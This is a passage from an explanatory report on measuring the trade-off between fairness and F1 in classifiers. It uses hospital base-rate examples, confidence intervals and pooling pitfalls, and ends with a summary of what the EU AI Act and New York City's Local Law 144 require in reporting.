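| False positive rate, A / B | 10% / 5% | 10% / 20% | 15% / 20% | 10% / 5% | 10% / 20% | 2% / 1% |
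| Selection rate, A / B | 38% / 27% | 38% / 44% | 43% / 44% | 11% / 6% | 11% / 21% | 3% / 2% |
| Recall gap, points | 20 ± 2 | 0 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 | 20 ± 9 | 0 ± 8 | 10 ± 10 |

Without the "best F1" column, a reader would wrongly credit the fairness requirement with the gain in the 40% hospital, which came from a better cut-off. The threshold study discussed earlier had the same problem. The "best F1" model also closes most of the recall gap.

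In the 2% hospital, the recall gap closed because the model now flags 21% of group B. Only 8% of those flagged need follow-up. The "best F1" model avoids most of these false alarms but misses more than half of the patients who need help. If the hospital chose the original cut-off because missing a patient is much worse than an unnecessary appointment, F1 is the wrong measure. The hospital should state how many unnecessary appointments it would accept to find one more patient, and compare the models on that basis.

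The number of positives in each group determines how far a reader can trust the recall gap. With 200 positives per group, the "closed" gap in the 2% hospital could be as large as 8 points in either direction. A developer who wants a margin of 5 points should set the minimum at the 370 positives per group mentioned earlier, before seeing any results. A group below the minimum should still appear in the table, with its counts. Leaving it out when calculating the gap can reverse a finding, as it did in the COMPAS and census results.

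Merging small groups can also hide poor performance on one of them. Rystrøm and colleagues point to a widely used set of skin images that researchers often divide into lighter skin (types I to III) and darker skin (types IV to VI). This division can mask poor performance on type VI, the darkest skin, which is very rare in the data.

The ± figures do not include the variation from training. To include it, a developer can repeat the whole procedure on 50 random splits, as Chen and colleagues did. For each split, the developer trains the models with and without the intervention on the same records, tests them on the same people and calculates the difference in F1. The report should give the median difference and the range that covers most of the splits. Dividing the spread by the square root of 50 would make the result look more certain than it is, because the splits reuse the same people.

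### A loss on one task and none on another

Calculating the change in F1 on the same patients gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate scores. Compared with the original model, equal recall raised F1 by 0.018 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.023) in the 40% hospital and lowered it by 0.086 (95% interval 0.073 to 0.098) in the 2% hospital.

The two changes average to a loss of 0.034, which matches neither hospital's result. Pooling all the patients gives a drop in F1 from 0.706 to 0.677, which also hides the gain in the 40% hospital. Both summaries depend on which hospitals are in the study. Adding another hospital with a high base rate could turn the average loss into a gain without changing anything for patients in the other two.

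A report should therefore have one line for each task, with the base rate next to the change in F1. A third hospital with a base rate of 5% could then see that its case is closer to that of the hospital with a 2% base rate, which an average would not show.

"No loss" also needs a definition. A developer can decide in advance how large a fall in F1 would matter, for example 0.01, and then classify each task by its interval:

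- If the whole interval is above −0.01, there is no loss that matters.
- If the whole interval is below −0.01, there is a loss that matters.
- If the interval includes −0.01, the data cannot settle the question.

By this standard, equal recall causes a clear loss in the 2% hospital but no loss that matters in the 40% hospital, even compared with the "best F1" model, where the change is −0.003 with an interval from −0.006 to −0.001. A change of −0.004 with an interval from −0.030 to 0.022 would be inconclusive, although papers often report such a result as "no significant loss".

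Fairness figures need the same caution. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study of AI hiring tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Pooling results across jobs can hide this discrimination. If a tool selects 30% of group A and 10% of group B for one job, and the reverse for another job with the same number of applicants from each group, each group's overall selection rate is 20%.

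### What the rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor New York City's Local Law 144 requires fairness and F1 results to be reported together. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, must state the system's accuracy and the measures they used. Their technical documentation must also cover accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used. The Act does not prescribe F1 or any fairness criterion. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says these duties will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. Local Law 144 is already in force, and the New York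 City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Its audits of automated hiring tools must report selection rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, along with each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. They do not have to report accuracy, precision or recall, so a tool that picked applicants at random could do well in an audit. Enforcement may be about to get stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, describes a more aggressive city enforcement agency and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.
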